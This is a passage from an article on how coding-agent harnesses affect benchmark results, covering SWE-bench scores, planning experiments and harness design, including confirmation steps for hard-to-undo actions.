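| Nebius-SWE-Rebench, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of this kind of loss to planning habits, such as how finely to divide the work and when to stop exploring. They point out that the original models vary less between harnesses. That is true in percentage points, but Qwen3-32B, which had no extra training, lost 72% of its score in mini-SWE-agent, a larger share than either trained model lost there. Some drops have a simpler cause, as when SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its tool calls in a format OpenCode couldn't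 read.

A separate experiment changed only the source of the plan. A 30-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen3, working in Claude Code, solved 42.8% of the tasks without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is the opposite of what happened to Haiku with its own fixed plan, and it suggests that a weak model benefits from a plan written by a stronger one. However, the planning model could first explore the code for up to 500 steps, so its plan could include the location of the fault. The gain may therefore come as much from the diagnosis as from the planning.

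They then trained the weaker model on 576 successful runs in which another model wrote a plan and then followed it. Afterwards it solved 52.8% of tasks without a plan and 55.8% with its own plan, nearly as many as with Sonnet's. It also improved in mini-SWE-agent, which it hadn't seen in training, from 37.2% to 42.4% when it wrote its own plan. A model can thus learn to carry out a planning stage that the harness previously had to impose.

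### Five harnesses and 184 issues

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source coding agents, all running GPT-4o, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The best agent solved 147 issues, while 184 were solved by at least one agent and only 52 by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that harnesses written by people leave a lot of a model's ability unused, since the same model solved 37 more issues across the five harnesses than with the best one alone.

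Chance explains some of this, because five attempts will solve more issues than one, even in the same harness. For the models that Liu and Han tested, a rerun changed between about 6% and 13% of outcomes. If GPT-4o's results varied as much, about half of the changes would be new successes, so one rerun of the best agent would have added roughly 10 to 20 issues, and four reruns would have added more. Hao and colleagues' figures don't separate this effect from the effect of the harness.

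GPT-4o is also an old model. Five harnesses around a current one would probably overlap more, because each would solve most of the issues.

### Whether the gains last

One interpretation of these results is that structure temporarily makes up for weaknesses that the next model won't have. Context resets and sprints fit this view, and so does the task list, which raised the success rate of only the smallest Nemotron model. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. The smaller lead is 8 tasks out of 300, which a rerun could change, but the decline agrees with the other evidence.

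Rajasekaran instead thinks that as models improve, the set of useful harness designs moves to harder work without shrinking. The best support comes from *Harness-of-Harness* (2026), which reports an experiment similar to Anthropic's. Its system had GPT-5.5 build 45 games in three rounds, with each round improving the previous version. The full system scored 71.5 out of 100. The score fell to 63.4 without revising the plan between rounds, 65.2 without feedback from testing, and 63.7 without starting from the previous version. Each of these parts added at least 6 points, even with a model as strong as GPT-5.5.

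A task's length alone doesn't make the harness important. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared harnesses on 36 long AI research tasks and found that the best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. The three models ranked in the same order with every harness. These were general coding harnesses, which don't add rounds of revision or an independent test. Lasting gains seem to come from giving the model something it wouldn't otherwise have, such as a fuller goal or a report from someone who tried the program, rather than from prescribing how it should work.

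Some structure serves purposes other than solving the task. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding harnesses. They found that mini-SWE-agent's reported SWE-bench scores are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size. Much of the additional code in the larger systems deals with safety, recovery from failures, and cost.

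Anthropic likewise recommends keeping dedicated tools for actions that are hard to undo, so that the harness can ask the user for confirmation and keep a readable log. The set of actions that need dedicated tools is changing, however, because Claude Code has an experimental mode in which a second Claude model judges whether each shell command is safe. Anthropic advises using this mode only when the user trusts the general direction of the work, and expects dedicated tools to remain useful for some high-stakes actions.
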